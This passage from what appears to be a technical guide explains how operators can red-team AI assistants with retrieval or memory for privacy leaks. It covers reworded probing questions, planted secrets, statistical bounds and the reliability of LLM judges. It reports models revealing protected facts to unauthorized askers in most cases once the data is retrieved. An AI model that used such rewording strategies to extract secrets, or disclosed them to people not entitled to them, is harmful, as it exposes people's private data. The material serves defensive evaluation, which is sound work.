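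*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) shows that running each prompt a few times can give an accurate average failure rate but miss many of the prompts that can fail. The study measured unsafe answers to risky prompts, without retrieval. With five runs per prompt, 7.50% of a Qwen model's answers were unsafe, and 771 prompts had produced at least one unsafe answer. With 150 runs per prompt, the rate was almost the same, at 7.54%, but the number of prompts had doubled to 1,554.

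### The worst wording

If each wording of a question has a 2% chance of leaking a secret and the wordings fail independently, the chance that at least one of eight wordings leaks it is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁸ = 0.149

or about 15%. If the wordings always fail together, the chance remains 2%.

Suppose a test has 100 secrets with eight wordings each, and 16 of the 800 combinations leak. The average is 2%, but the leaks could be distributed in very different ways:

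| Pattern | Average leak rate | Secrets that leak under at least one wording |
|---|---|---|
| Two secrets leak under all eight wordings | 2% | 2% |
| Sixteen secrets leak under one wording each | 2% | 16% |

In the first pattern, the operator should check whether two files have the wrong permissions. In the second, sixteen employees' data is at risk, and fixing individual files or blocking particular questions would probably not help much.

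Real results fall between these extremes. Maldonado Romero asked for each detail in three ways and ran each once. The table compares the percentage of leaks with the percentage that independent wordings would have produced:

| Model | Direct request | Request with a reason | Urgent request | At least one | At least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.1 | 22.0 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 60.3 |
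| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.3 | 40.5 | 32.9 | 47.7 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 38.7 | 33.3 | 40.6 | 54.6 | 75.7 |

Different wordings tended to expose the same secrets, largely because email addresses and phone numbers leaked easily and card numbers hardly ever did. Even so, testing only the most effective wording would have understated the leak rate by 7 to 14 percentage points.

Some of the extra leaks found by rewording a question may be due to chance, so the operator has to run the original question as many times as all the rewordings combined. If 12 secrets leak across eight wordings with 20 runs each, and 11 leak across 160 runs of the original, rewording has added little.

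### Silence is not protection

An assistant may keep a secret only because it never found the information. *MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) simulated 50 people over 15 days and gave each an assistant with a record of their conversations. Other people then asked these assistants for protected facts. The person asking was entitled to the answer for 71 questions and not entitled for 73.

With keyword search, the five models tested revealed the fact to people who weren't entitled to it in only 4–19% of answers. But for 76.7% of those questions, the search did not rank the relevant conversation in the top ten, and its median rank was 77 out of about 409. When Zhang and Ma gave the models the relevant conversation directly, the models revealed the fact in 75–99% of answers. Across all the set-ups, only 0.7% of the answers without a leak were explicit refusals. Most of the others said the assistant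 didn't know.

The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the prompt did not say who was allowed to know each fact. A current model with a clear privacy instruction would probably leak less. Still, labeling each request as allowed or denied barely helped, and the models revealed the fact in 71–99% of denied cases.

An operator can check for this kind of false safety by repeating the test with Nora's file placed directly in the prompt. If the assistant leaks it often in this test but rarely in normal use, the company is relying on its retriever to miss the file, and a better retriever could make the leaks much more common.

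Questions from entitled people reveal the same problem. With keyword search, they received the fact in at most 3% of cases, so the system was not distinguishing between people who could know it and people who couldn't. Zhang and Ma combine the two sides in one score:

score = 2PU / (P + U)

where P is the share of forbidden requests for which the assistant withholds the fact, and U is the share of permitted requests for which it gives the fact correctly. Refusing everyone makes U zero, and telling everyone makes P zero, so both give a score of zero.

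*HEAMS* (2026), a test of memory systems for AI agents, instead counts the tasks that an assistant completes helpfully without revealing anything it shouldn't. Four of its seven set-ups show why this is useful:

| Set-up | Forbidden details revealed | Helpful answers | Helpful answers without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.2% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| All data in the prompt | 50.8% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
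| MilaMem, a memory system | 35.3% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem, recalling only what the task needs | 16.7% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

The assistant without memory has by far the lowest leak rate, but only because it has almost no information to leak. The assistant with limited recall has the best combined result, although it still reveals one forbidden detail in six.

### What to report

Suppose the operator plants 100 secrets and writes an innocent and a probing question about each, in eight wordings. Tom's account sends these 1,600 queries, and the HR officer's account sends 800. Each of Tom's queries that exposes a secret gets 20 answers. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

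| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | Tom's queries that bring the secret to the generator / all his queries | 240 / 1,600 = 15% |
| Leak rate | Exposure rate × share of the resulting answers that leak | 15% × 160 / 4,800 = 0.5% |
| Worst-wording leak rate | Secrets that leak under at least one wording / all secrets | 12 / 100 = 12% |
| Wrongful refusals | HR officer's queries that don't get the secret / all the officer's queries | 64 / 800 = 8% |

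If the operator reports only the leak rate, readers will learn that one answer in 200 leaks, but not that the test extracted one secret in eight. The worst-wording rate rises with the number of wordings and runs, so the operator should always state both numbers. Separating innocent from probing questions also helps, because permission checks and input filters affect them differently. The operator can use the logs to tell whether a wrongful refusal happened because the assistant withheld a secret it had received or because the retriever never found it.

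### How certain is the result?

If a test of 300 independent trials finds no leaks, the true leak rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no leaks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. In general, when a test finds no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 papers on RAG defences and had serious concerns about uncertainty in 72 of them, typically because the papers gave a single figure without a confidence interval or a statistical test.

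Wordings of the same question are not independent trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the number of trials by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials per secret, and ρ measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 for independent trials to 1 for trials that always have the same result. For 30 secrets with ten trials each and no leaks, the limits are:

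| ρ | Effective number of trials | Highest leak rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

A test that finds no leaks cannot be used to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count secrets instead of trials. An operator who wants a tighter limit should plant more secrets, because adding wordings may help little.

If the test finds leaks, the operator can calculate an interval with the random resampling that Ning and Li used, but drawing whole secrets instead of questions. Maldonado Romero resampled whole conversations and got an interval of 35.7% to 41.6% around DeepSeek-R1's 38.7%. The method fails when the test finds no leaks, because every random draw then also has none.

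Testers should also state what they are counting, such as prompts or answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. This gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The model answered each prompt five times, but Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer.

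Even a correct interval applies only to secrets like the planted ones. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of questions that the set represents. If the operator planted only leave records, the results provide little evidence about whether the system would leak salaries.

### Recognising a leak

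Exact matching works well for secrets with a fixed form. In *PrivDrift*, adding a language model as a judge to a program that compared text after removing formatting differences raised the measured leak rate by at most 1.1 percentage points. Exact matching works badly when an answer can express the secret in many ways. *AgentLeak* (2026) found that pattern matching produced no false positives but caught only 8% of leaks. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, searching for short exact answers caught 51.8% of the cases in which people judged that a fact had been recovered.

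The model judge in *AgentLeak* caught 92.6% of leaks and wrongly flagged 6.2% of harmless text. These false alarms are a serious problem when leaks are rare. If 20 of 1,000 answers leak, such a judge would find about 19 of them and raise about 61 false alarms. The worst-wording measure makes the problem worse, because with eight answers per secret and independent errors, the judge would wrongly flag about 40% of safe secrets at least once. People therefore need to read the flagged answers before anyone reports a worst-wording rate.

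The operator can use the retrieval logs to rule out many false alarms. If Nora's file never reached the generator but the judge flags an answer for revealing her illness, the flag is almost certainly due to a mistake by the judge or a coincidence. These cases also let the operator estimate the judge's false alarm rate without extra labelling.

Judges are most reliable when the rules are explicit. *AgentCIScope* (2026) gave its judge clear rules about who could receive what, and the judge agreed with people on 95.5% of 157 protected details. The judge in *MEMARENA* agreed with the majority of three people on 94.1% of permission questions. Agreement with the researchers' labels was much lower in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), where judges decided whether a disclosure was appropriate. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.45 and rose to 0.59 when the judges could see people's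 comments on other answers. The majority view of human annotators reached only 0.62. A test with planted secrets avoids much of this difficulty because the operator has already decided who may know what.

Partial and inferred leaks are harder to recognise, for people as well as models. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) separates details that an answer reveals with certainty from those a reader could infer or guess from a stereotype. When eight people labelled the same ten answers, pairs of them agreed on inferred disclosure only 56.6% of the time. They had written guidelines but no practice round, and ten answers is a small sample. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) checked another benchmark's judge and found a kappa of about 0.51. The two people who reviewed the judge's decisions disagreed only about text that a defence had rewritten, for example by replacing details with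 vaguer terms.

Operators can also measure hints without having to define a leak, by adapting the two-choice test of Holtzman and West. They prepare two versions of the store, one in which Nora had a slipped disc and one in which she had depression, and ask the system the same question with each. Another model reads one answer and guesses which version it came from. If the answers carry no information about her illness, the guesses will be right about half the time. With 100 answers, 40 to 60 correct guesses could be chance. A result outside that range shows that the answers reveal something about the illness, even if no single answer looks like a leak.

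### When to test again

A system needs a full retest when its model changes. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can damage its ability to judge which personal details are appropriate for a task. Training a generator to answer paraphrases consistently is also fine-tuning, so an operator who does this should check for leaks afterwards. A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Holtzman and West found no traces of the secret in stories written by models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but traces appeared in two model families at 12 billion parameters and above.

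A new retriever can expose facts that the old one missed. When Zhang and Ma replaced keyword search with dense retrieval, the combined score for most models rose from near zero to between 41 and 54 out of 100. Almost all of the gain came from a single fact meant only for friends, which the assistants then also leaked to people who were not friends.

Templates also matter. In another of their tests, changing the system prompt and the format of the retrieved passages, but not their content, made all five models better at recognising questions that their records could not answer. An assistant that is worse at this may be more likely to answer a question about the leave limit with Nora's eleven weeks.

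New documents and changed permissions mainly affect exposure. After every index update, the operator can rerun the searches without generating answers, which takes little compute. The operator then needs to repeat the full test only if the planted files start to appear in results for users who shouldn't see them.

The operator should also reserve some secrets and wordings that are not used in routine testing. Someone who adjusts the system prompt until a confidential file stops leaking may have stopped the leak only for the questions in the test. Testing with the reserved secrets and wordings before release shows whether the improvement extends to wordings that nobody has tuned the system for.
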